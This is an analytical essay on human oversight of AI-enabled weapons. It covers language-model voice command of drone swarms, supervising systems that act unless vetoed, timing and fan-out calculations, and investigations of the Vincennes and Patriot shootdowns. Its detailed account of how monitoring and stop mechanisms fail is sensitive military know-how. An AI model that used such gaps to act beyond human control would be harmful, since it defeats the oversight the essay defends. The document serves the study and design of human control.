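*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, cites two unnamed people who said OpenAI's model would only translate voice commands into digital instructions. They said it would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. Defence officials quoted by The Decoder also wanted to limit generative AI to translation. This limit keeps the model from choosing targets on its own initiative, but a mistranslated order can still send the wrong drone or make the right one do something the operator didn't order.

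*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in one experimental system. Speech-recognition software transcribed each spoken order, and a small language model turned the text into a record with an action, an addressee, any details and a confidence score. The model could choose among 13 actions and nine addressees, such as "drone two" or "team red". It got both the action and the addressee right in 70% of cases with clean audio and 63% with background noise. In one case, the software transcribed "Drone four, zoom" as "Drone person". When the model had no instructions for correcting misheard words, it got 51% of cases right with clean audio and 42% with noise.

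If the system handles 70% of orders correctly, a series of five would go through without a mistake only about 17% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody catches them. Field results could be better, because the researchers used synthetic voices, some of which even people found hard to understand, and deliberately left out the addressee in 15% of orders. Results could also be worse, because no human operators took part, and real operators may mumble, shout or change their minds in the middle of a sentence.

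Some errors came from ambiguous wording, which even a perfect transcript would not resolve. In this system, "abort" ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, while "suspend" makes it hover. "Stop what you are doing" could mean either. Ameri and colleagues' rules require confirmation before an "abort", even when the model's confidence is high. For an unarmed drone, this prevents a misheard word from ending the mission. An armed drone should hold its fire and then ask which command was meant, because both include stopping.

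Their other confirmation rules depend on the confidence score. The system carries out an ordinary order if the score is above one threshold, asks for confirmation if it is below that, and asks the operator to repeat the order if it is below a second, lower threshold. Raising the thresholds prevents more errors but interrupts the operator more often, and Ameri and colleagues warn that constant questions could make the system unusable.

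Orders also leave things out. *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for drone swarms, gives a language model the positions of three drones and the command "Form a triangle around the center", and the model returns exact coordinates. The command doesn't specify the triangle's size, its height above the ground or which centre is meant. The centre could be the origin of the coordinate system or the midpoint of the drones' positions, which are nearly a metre apart horizontally in the published example. With an order to "form up around the village", the two readings could be kilometres apart, and either would produce valid coordinates.

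In *UAVGENT* (2026), a language model stores a summary of what the user wants and keeps checking the drones against it. The summary records whether the drones should stay at a fixed place, follow a target or search. This check can correct a drone that drifts off course. But if the model has recorded "guard the convoy" as an order to stay at a fixed place, it will keep sending the drones back to where the convoy used to be.

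### Restating the order as limits

Somebody has to check the interpretation before the system acts on it. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) gives part of this job to ordinary software. A language model turns a typed or spoken order into a branching plan for a robot swarm, and a separate program rejects the plan if it is malformed or contains an action not on an approved list. Without examples in its instructions, the model produced no acceptable plans for the test orders before additional training, and acceptable plans for 72% of them afterward. With two examples, the trained model reached 98%.

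The check behind these percentages tests a plan's form but not whether the plan does what the order means. One test order tells the robots to avoid an obstacle and turn green. A plan that turned them green first and avoided the obstacle afterwards could still pass, because every action in it is allowed. Majeed and Majid accept that a correct plan must pass the check, but that passing doesn't show a plan is correct.

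The commander is the only person who can compare the plan with the intention, and needs to see it as limits rather than as a repetition of the order. If the system answers "Understood: guard the convoy", the commander learns only that it recorded the words. The restatement should also show which values the model supplied. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes a system in which the model starts with objectives and constraints that it may have inferred from the user's request, and a commander could easily take these for their own. For the spoken order "Guard the convoy until it is through the valley", a useful restatement might look like this:

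| Limit | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Move with the convoy | Model's assumption |
| Attack only vehicles that match the launcher profile | Standing order |
| Attack only within 1 km of the convoy | Model's assumption |
| Make no more than two attacks | Standing order |
| Stop when the last lorry passes the north bridge | Model's reading of "through the valley" |
| Hold fire if the link fails | Standing order |

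The commander can now see that there is no time limit, so the order would remain active if the convoy broke down. The 1-kilometre limit covers only about 3 square kilometres at any moment, but as a short convoy travels 20 kilometres, the circle passes over a total of about 43 square kilometres, containing an average of 21 or 22 crane trucks. The restatement should therefore include the total area as well as the radius.

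A commander in a hurry may still approve the list without reading it, just as a reviewer may approve a target without checking it. Putting the model's assumptions at the top would help, because the commander has not seen them before. After approval, ordinary software should enforce the limits so the language model cannot reinterpret them during the mission.

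## Supervising a system that acts unless stopped

After the commander activates the weapon that guards the convoy, a supervisor may watch it and stop any attack that looks wrong. The supervisor is "on the loop", meaning that an attack goes ahead unless they stop it. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting of independent experts, lists what the supervisor needs: continuous situation awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a radio link or a physical switch.

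### Testing awareness and the stop command

Testers can check a supervisor's awareness by freezing a simulation without warning and asking questions. For the convoy, they might ask what the weapon is tracking, why the target matched the launcher profile, and what will be next to the target in 20 seconds. These questions test the three levels of situation awareness in turn. *Human control of AI systems* warns of a bias towards controlling a system's technical performance at the expense of other risks, so the questions should also cover the surroundings. For example, a supervisor may know the drone's battery level but not know that a bus has stopped behind the truck.

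Testers can check the stop command by sending it in every mode, at the longest range and under jamming, and counting how often it works. They need many attempts, because a command that fails one time in 20 still has a 21% chance of working 30 times in a row.

All the conditions must hold at the same time, and a single fault can cause two of them to fail. The same radio link may carry video to the supervisor and the stop command to the weapon, so jamming it would block both.

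### Whether the supervisor has enough time

Time is the easiest condition to write as a formula. The supervisor can stop an attack only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to send the command and have it take effect < time until the attack is irreversible

Suppose the weapon selects a crane truck and immediately fires a missile that takes 40 seconds to arrive and cannot turn away in the last 10. The supervisor therefore has 30 seconds to stop the attack. The supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice the alert, 12 to understand what the weapon is attacking and 8 to decide to stop it. The command then takes 3 seconds to reach the missile and turn it away. These steps take 28 seconds in total, so the missile turns away in time.

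If the alert appears 5 seconds late, the total is 33 seconds and the missile hits the truck. The supervisor made the right decision and the stop command worked, but the system still failed to meet the time condition.

An average of 28 seconds isn't good enough either, because people are sometimes slower than average. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, about 34% of interventions will take longer than 30 seconds. For 99% of them to succeed, the supervisor would need a window of about 40 seconds.

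A faster radio could save at most 3 seconds in this example. The supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and decide, but hurrying those steps encourages the automatic reasoning that Sharkey warns about. Giving the supervisor more time may be better. The ICRC suggests designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and has enough time to intervene before an attack begins. Waiting 30 seconds before firing at a parked truck would usually do little harm to the mission. It would also let the supervisor stop the attack before launch, without relying on an order reaching a missile in flight and working.

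### Why people who only watch respond late

The 5 seconds for noticing and the 12 for understanding hold only if the supervisor is attentive. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves an operator two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. Monitoring makes people worse at taking over. They notice failures later and handle them less well than people who are actively controlling a system. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Despite its name, the problem can affect someone who is formally on the loop.

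Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe several causes, which affect different parts of the time formula. Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for a rare event, declines during long periods of watching, so the supervisor takes longer to notice a problem. A supervisor who has lost track of what the system is doing takes longer to understand the problem. Complacency, or too much trust in a reliable machine, can lead the supervisor to leave it alone. Operators who rarely control a system by hand also lose the skill to do so, which matters when a stop button is not enough.

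After automated Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane described the job of supervising them as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic", Breaking Defense reports.

Most of the founding experiments are decades old and come from civilian human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of AI that applies rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Participants who had kept more control during normal operation stayed more aware and were better able to do the task by hand, according to Willems and Heiney's summary in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*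 (2002).

Kaber and Endsley then tested ten ways of dividing work between a person and a computer, from manual control to full automation. Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes in time and received penalties for letting them through. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the computer handed control to the student three times, at random intervals, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was happening.

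The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped come up with strategies. But they let the most boxes reach the deadline under fully manual control, so the experiment doesn't support getting rid of automation.

The results for failures are more relevant to weapons. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, appears to describe the same experiment. According to Willems and Heiney's summary, people recovered better from a failure if they had helped carry out the actions, and more slowly if the system had let them line up targets in advance. A supervisor who approves 20 targets and then watches a weapon work through them may also be slow to recover from a failure.

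This evidence is limited. Thirty students did four trials each, an average of only 12 trials for each way of dividing the work, and situation awareness was better at some of the higher levels of automation.

Professionals have this problem too. Willems and Heiney tested 16 certified air traffic controllers in a realistic simulation, with light or heavy traffic and with no, limited or full automated decision support. More automation lowered the controllers' awareness and increased their workload. They also trusted the software least in heavy traffic, when they most needed help. Some of this may have been because they were new to the software.

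A recent experiment had more mixed results on vigilance. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 volunteers to supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. They had to detect significant changes in the flight readings, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and judge whether each followed a simple rule. People responded more slowly after longer waits, but the difference in response time between the shortest and longest waits works out at only about a quarter of a second. Over the session, they blinked more often and for longer, which suggests declining alertness, but they did not become measurably slower or less accurate.

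Participants' judgements were right 90% of the time, but this figure leaves out every change to which a participant gave no response. These are the most important cases for a weapon that acts unless stopped. Ficarella and colleagues put them at about 10% of trials. Their other figures suggest up to 16%, since 12 people with 152 required responses each should have given 1,824, and the analysis covers 1,533.

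The researchers also tried to predict slow responses from eye movements in the preceding seconds. Their best model was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A warning system with that accuracy would miss many inattentive supervisors and interrupt many attentive ones.

Making the weapon more reliable doesn't solve the problem. Endsley's review of decades of research, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. In an analysis of 14 studies cited by another review, *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, Onnasch and colleagues compare automation to a tree being felled: "the higher they are, the further they fall". None of these experiments involved real weapons, so they cannot show how often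 a weapon's supervisor would miss an error. They do give armed forces good reason to measure this before assuming that a supervisor who is present is ready to take over.

### Stopping a system and taking it over

Pressing a stop button takes one decision, but an operator who takes over must do the machine's job, starting from whatever state it is in. A presentation published by the National Academies describes two ways this goes wrong. Some operators stop watching the process and do not notice the failure. Others notice it but misunderstand what the automation is doing, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

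Automation can also hide a problem until it is serious. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a failing engine. The pilot did not realise anything was wrong, and when the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered. A weapon's supervisor needs to see whether the system is within its limits and how much it is compensating to stay there.

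In 2009, the crew of Air France Flight 447 had to take over when the airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot switched itself off. Breaking Defense reports that the crew could not work out what had happened. The junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. The automation had worked as designed, but the design required people to understand an unfamiliar emergency within moments.

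Igor Cherepinsky, who led helicopter autonomy programmes at the manufacturer Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers often hand control back to a person when they don't know how to program a solution. He proposed a computer that returns a task only when it has confirmed the pilot is ready. This should help if the pilot is overloaded or distracted, but less so if the computer can no longer fly the aircraft and therefore cannot wait.

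Stopping can also be dangerous. A stationary ground robot can probably stop safely, but the ICRC points out that an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and that a car that brakes suddenly on a busy motorway may cause a crash. Switching off a ship's defences to prevent an attack on one wrong target would leave the crew exposed to incoming missiles. The supervisor may therefore need a command that cancels one attack but keeps the system running.

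For cases where intervention is impossible or unsafe, the ICRC recommends built-in fail-safe mechanisms, such as one that deactivates the system when it meets an unknown environment. These mechanisms rely on the system detecting that something is wrong, so a weapon that confidently mistakes a crane truck for a launcher would not trigger one.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The Pentagon's contest for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet depends partly on how many vehicles one person can look after. Engineers call this number fan-out and estimate it as:

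fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a drone can be left alone for 120 seconds and each intervention takes 20. While the first drone flies by itself, the operator has time for six others, which gives a fan-out of 120 / 20 + 1 = 7. If the operator also has to wait 20 seconds during each intervention, perhaps for a new image to load, every intervention takes 40 seconds and the fan-out falls to 120 / 40 + 1 = 4.

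The formula assumes that all the drones need the same amount of attention, that they need it one after another, and that the operator can switch between them instantly. With seven drones, the operator spends 20 seconds on each and returns to the first after 140 seconds, just as it needs attention again. This leaves no time for a radio call, a second look or a break. Seven is therefore the most the operator could manage under perfect conditions, and a safe number would be lower.

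More autonomy lets the operator leave each drone alone for longer, but this may not increase fan-out if each intervention also takes longer. Suppose an upgrade doubles the time a drone can be left alone, from 120 to 240 seconds. An operator who has lost track of the drone may then need 40 seconds to intervene instead of 20, because they have to work out what it has been doing. The fan-out would be 240 / 40 + 1 = 7, the same as before.

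The formula fails when several drones need help at once. Suppose all seven select a wrong target at the same time and will attack in 30 seconds unless the operator stops them. Each drone takes 20 seconds to deal with, so the operator stops the first attack but would need 40 seconds to stop the second. Six of the seven attacks go ahead, even though, according to the formula, one person can supervise all seven drones.

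Drones would rarely have emergencies at the same time if the emergencies were independent. If each drone had a 1% chance of an emergency in any given minute, two or more would have one in the same minute about once in an eight-hour shift. But drones in the same fleet often share software, so a type of truck that confuses one may confuse all of them. An enemy who jams one link may also jam the others. Planners who use a quiet day to decide how many drones each person can supervise will have too few supervisors when several drones have emergencies at once.

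A single command that makes every drone hold fire would help, because the operator would need to make only one decision and could then examine the seven targets one at a time, without a deadline. The command would also interrupt any correct attacks, so it suits a fleet looking for parked trucks much better than one shooting down missiles.

### Comparing approval with veto

Approval and veto can look almost identical on a screen, because in both cases the person sees a proposed target and can reject it. If the person doesn't answer, a system that needs approval won't act, but one that acts unless vetoed will.

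Suppose a system proposes 200 targets, of which 180 are launchers and 20 are other vehicles. The supervisor, like the careful reviewer in the earlier example, rejects 80% of wrong targets and 10% of right ones, but has time to check only 100. If those 100 have the same mix as the full list, they include 90 launchers and 10 other vehicles.

| Rule | Launchers attacked | Launchers left alone | Other vehicles attacked |
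|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, with 100 targets checked | 81 | 99 | 2 |
| Veto, with 100 targets checked | 171 | 9 | 12 |
| Either rule, with all 200 checked | 162 | 18 | 4 |

If reviewers have time to check every target, the two rules give the same result. They differ only in the 100 targets nobody checked, which the approval rule leaves alone and the veto rule attacks. The veto rule therefore adds 90 correct attacks and 10 wrong ones. With the earlier detector, whose flags were right only 31% of the time, it would add 31 correct attacks and 69 wrong ones. Its results depend heavily on the system's accuracy. The approval rule depends heavily on having enough reviewers, because it leaves alone any target they don't reach.

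A failed radio link has the same effect as a supervisor who runs out of time, because no order reaches the weapon. A weapon that needs approval does not attack, but one that the supervisor can only veto does, unless the commander has told it to hold fire when it loses contact.

The table is based on the assumption that people check equally carefully under both rules, which may not be true. Kaber and Endsley's experiment included arrangements close to both rules. In one, the computer generated options and the student selected one, while in another the computer also made the selection and the student supervised. The number of boxes dealt with did not differ significantly between the two. This is weak evidence that the rules work equally well, because there were too few trials to rule out a real difference, and the researchers measured how much work got done rather than how many of the computer's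 mistakes people caught.

Supervisors may check an attack less carefully when it goes ahead unless they veto it than when it needs their approval. The ICRC warns of a "moral buffer", in which operators shift responsibility for a decision onto the machine. Supervisors may also be influenced by the tendency to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, since under a veto a wrong attack happens if they do nothing. A supervisor who is unsure about a target may therefore find it easier to let the attack go ahead than to approve it.

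### When a veto is defensible

The strongest case for giving a crew a veto, rather than requiring its approval, is defence against incoming missiles. Suppose a ship detects a missile 24 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 80 seconds, so a crew that needs 28 seconds to approve a response has 52 seconds left to intercept it. At 900 metres a second, the missile arrives in about 27 seconds, before the crew can approve a response. Three of the slower missiles arriving together could also overwhelm the crew, because approving each response separately would take 84 seconds.

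A crew that is too slow to approve the first shot is also too slow to veto it. People can still decide when to turn on the automatic mode, set its limits and turn it off if it makes a mistake. The ICRC notes that a system may have more than one loop in which people can intervene, including one for specific functions and one for general goals. A ship's officer may be unable to stop the first wrong shot but able to prevent later ones. The case for automatic defence therefore rests mainly on limits on the weapon and its surroundings, with the veto as a second safeguard.

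When the ICRC reviewed autonomous weapons in 2019, armed forces mostly used them under the supervision of a person who could stop an attack. The ICRC cited a count of 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, of which 49 met its definition of an autonomous weapon. Most of the 49 defended ships, bases or territory against projectiles, and nearly all had a human supervisor. They attacked objects and vehicles, and armed forces mostly used their autonomous modes for limited periods. The ICRC found none in use that attacked people without human authorisation. The count is now several years old, and reports of Ukrainian munitions striking without approval in the last stage of flight suggest that practice has changed.

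The argument from missile defence does not apply to a munition searching a town for parked launchers. If the supervisor has 10 seconds to veto an attack, the 28-second intervention comes 18 seconds too late. For most parked vehicles, the commander could have the munition wait for approval. A town also contains more objects that resemble the target, so a larger share of the unchecked attacks would be mistakes.

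A supervisor in that position would be on the loop only in name. So would one who has plenty of time but lacks information about the target, a working stop command, or enough training. According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He argued that people need more expertise as automation increases, because they must understand a complex system well enough to know when to intervene.

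## Finding out why a wrong engagement happened

Suppose the weapon guarding the convoy destroys a crane truck. Calling this "human error" or "machine error" does little to prevent the next mistake. An investigator can learn more by following the information through the system and asking five questions in order:

1. What did the sensors record?
2. What did the system conclude?
3. What did the screen show?
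4. What did people say and believe?
5. What could they still have done?

The same wreck could result from dust on the lens, a wrong label, a box drawn around the wrong vehicle or a supervisor who misread the screen, but each cause needs a different remedy. The last question matters even if every earlier step went wrong, because a supervisor with enough time and a working stop command might still have saved the truck. To answer it fairly, the investigator has to consider only what people could have known at the time.

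### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the Airbus and killed about 290 people.

The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, the official investigator, Fogarty (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found large differences.

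| | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending shortly before launch; several people remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Civilian code 6760 only | Military code 1100 and civilian code 6675 |

The radar data were right. Crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also remembered a climbing aircraft with a civilian code in the 6700s.

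The military code has a plausible explanation. A transponder is a radio that answers an electronic challenge with a code. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used code 1100, and the ship's identification supervisor saw this code once, on a device that picked up replies only from an area that operators had to move by hand. He had selected the Airbus as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his screen followed the aircraft, but the device kept receiving replies from around the airport. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather.

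The system drew no conclusion about the type of aircraft. An operator first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", following a standing procedure. After the supervisor announced an F-14, another crew member added "F-14" to the track on the large screens, so everyone who looked at them saw a colleague's guess as part of the official picture. The labels had room for only 24 characters, which left little space to explain that this one depended on a single momentary reading.

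The captain and his main advisers worked from these large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. They had to get it from a small readout on an individual console. One of the large screens also showed the airliners' route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. The Airbus was well inside the corridor, but the captain was suspicious because it was three or four miles from the centre.

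The false reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who passed on track data by voice. He believed the aircraft was an F-14 and feared that the gunboats were distracting his superiors, so he used every gap on the voice circuit to warn them. His own readout would have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also considered the simpler explanation that the coordinator or his listeners had confused range with altitude. As an aircraft approaches, a series of ranges such as "15, 14, 13" can sound like a descent in thousands of feet.

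The remembered figure of 7,800 feet was a real altitude, but it came from 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the aircraft was falling towards the sea.

The crew had chances to notice the mistake. One officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The captain had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. The senior air-warfare officer could have checked the altitude on the readout in front of him, but he told investigators that he had relied on people he knew to be reliable. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. That was enough time to glance at the readout, but this officer was also handling radio traffic about the air and surface battles.

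The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft harmless, partly because his ship detected no fighter radar from it. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, reports that the captain did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, then head of Centcom, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and had taken off from a military airfield during a battle. Crist issued the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

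Fogarty recommended no punishment for anyone. His technical recommendations included considering whether to show altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the identification device follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted radio warnings to include the aircraft's transponder code, because the existing wording did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was addressing.

### Did the crew overrule Aegis?

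The inquiry doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the Vincennes crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of an airliner. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type and that this was still "a matter for human judgment".

Aegis had correct data, but the data did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner. The steady climb and civilian code fitted one, yet any aircraft could send a civilian code, and US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use such codes and follow commercial routes. Somebody still had to weigh the evidence and identify the aircraft.

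The claim is partly true. Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired. But someone would have had to interpret the data, since no display labelled the aircraft an airliner. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no machine recommendation to reject. They also showed little sign of distrusting the radar. They trusted each other's reports and did not check them against the radar.

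### The change of track number

The false report of a descent may also have come from a change in the number that identified the aircraft. The Vincennes first tracked the Airbus as 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. Cox writes that the system then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, somebody replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

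The 1988 inquiry does not report this exchange. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 and concluded that no crossover between tracks had occurred. But someone could still have asked about the old number after it had been reassigned to another aircraft.

One detail in the inquiry's timeline fits Cox's account. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was then 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the one in the ship's later report but far from the Airbus's 385 knots. This doesn't prove the captain received data about the wrong aircraft. Cox was writing 30 years later, and the coordinator's mistaken reports could have caused the confusion without any mix-up over numbers. But an interface could prevent such a mix-up by answering a question about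 4474 with "This number now belongs to another aircraft."

### The Tornado

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the army psychologist quoted earlier, examines how the Army's Patriot system came to shoot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator is in the loop in Patriot's semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A Patriot battery's radar tracked it correctly as it began to descend, but the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic challenge. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the screen showed a missile symbol heading straight for the battery. The crew fired, killing both people on the Tornado.

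The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, which criticised the programmed criteria behind that symbol. These were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

Broad criteria have the same base-rate problem as the launcher detector. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft make a similar descent during the campaign and one in 200 has a silent transponder. If Iraq fires one anti-radiation missile at the battery, six objects will meet the criteria, five of them friendly.

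Two faults contributed to the failure to identify the Tornado. The battery could request an encrypted code, but the board concluded that the aircraft's transponder was faulty, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used. Loading them might not have helped, because a transponder without power cannot send either kind of code.

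A better connection to headquarters might have helped more. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired without a person. The ministry did not specify the battery's mode in its summary, but it described the crew deciding to launch.

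The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had focused on general threats rather than false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had a strong reason not to wait, because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

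Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the crew had followed its self-defence rules and that the engagement had no single cause. The recommendations included checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and making sure pilots get a warning whenever it fails.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

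In the second incident, interference between radars produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries below him were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. He either did not know they were in that mode or did not remember it under pressure. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach, and because there was no ballistic missile, it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

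The safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. A useful display might have read "Ready: launcher will fire at track 17 immediately", so that the director could see what his order would do.

An Army board found that the director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and it recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crew had followed their training and probably did not know that an aircraft was in danger. His objection is convincing about blame, but the board's finding still matters for design. If the evidence was available, investigators need to know where it appeared and whether anyone could have understood it while the missile was in flight.

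Hawley also looks for causes that predate the war. In 1992, he wrote a paper warning the Army about using Patriot in automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Near misses had been reported in the 1991 Gulf War, and similar errors had appeared in later tests. Hawley has an obvious interest in showing that he was right, but the tests and near misses suggest that the Army had other reasons for caution. Instead, it reduced its crews' training and experience.

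### Comparing the cases

The crew of the Vincennes misreported good data, while the crews in the Patriot cases acted on bad classifications. The table gives a rough judgement of which changes could have prevented each shootdown.

| Change | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show whether the aircraft is climbing on the main display | Possibly | Unlikely by itself | No, because the track was false |
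| Use narrower criteria for missiles | Not relevant | Probably | Unclear |
| Connect the crew to a wider air picture | Possibly | Probably | Unclear |
| State that "ready" means "fire" | Not relevant | Not relevant | Probably |

Telling crews to trust the machine more might have helped on the Vincennes, but it would have made the Patriot problem worse. Both crews needed a quick way to check a conclusion against the evidence behind it. The Vincennes crew had this evidence on a console, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked much of it and might have failed even if it had been very careful.

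The captain of the Vincennes relied on subordinates to manage the air battle unless he objected, whereas the Army encouraged its Patriot crews to trust the software. The captain had also moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the position that should have provided a second check.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, describes requiring an operator's permission before firing as standard peacetime practice on Aegis ships. This is more cautious than using Patriot in automatic mode, but it doesn't show that the Navy was safer overall. The two services faced different threats, and a few accidents are too small a sample for a comparison. According to Hawley, Patriot had 11 engagements in the 2003 war, including those of the two friendly aircraft, but there is no similar count for Aegis.

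### Has air defence made a minimal human role normal?

Bode and Watts (2021) see such accidents as part of a larger pattern. For *Meaning-less Human Control*, they catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied failures involving four of them, including Patriot and the system on the Vincennes. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling weapons to passively supervising them. The operators' remaining role is small but extremely difficult, because they must understand a complex situation within seconds and notice when the machine is wrong.

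Bode and Watts think decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm that such a role is acceptable. States can then debate human control at the UN while their armed forces set a lower standard through everyday use. Bode and Watts want international law to require that the human operator understands how the system selects targets and where it fails, knows enough about the situation, and can scrutinise the machine's decisions. They would also keep the operator's ability to abort an attack.

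The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fits this argument well. They had been taught to trust the system rather than to recognise its false alarms, they lacked the wider air picture, and they had little time to question the symbol on their screen. The Vincennes case fits less well because people had a large role in it and performed it badly under pressure. The crew themselves misidentified the aircraft, and the captain had to turn a firing key.

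One reply is that in missile defence, people may be too slow to approve each shot. Even Hawley, a severe critic of Patriot's use, accepts this for large salvos of ballistic missiles. Montgomery describes a fictional attack in which a destroyer has less than five seconds left when the crew sounds the alarm, and it can't be saved because it needs human permission to fire. She argues that policymakers overestimate both the time available and the quality of human judgement. Her scenario shows how requiring human approval could get people killed, but because it is fictional, it isn't evidence of how often this would happen.

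This reply is much weaker in crowded airspace. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a threat, but Patriot shared its airspace with friendly aircraft.

It is harder to establish whether practice has created a general norm. A study of accidents can show how control failed, but not how much control people had in ordinary engagements. Armed forces can also take authority back. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Bode and Watts acknowledge that accidents have changed some operating practices, but say the accidents have not led to a broader reconsideration of automation.

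### What an interface should record

The first public account of the Vincennes shootdown was badly wrong. Crowe said the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Several witnesses remembered a descent, and without the ship's tapes the inquiry might have accepted their account.

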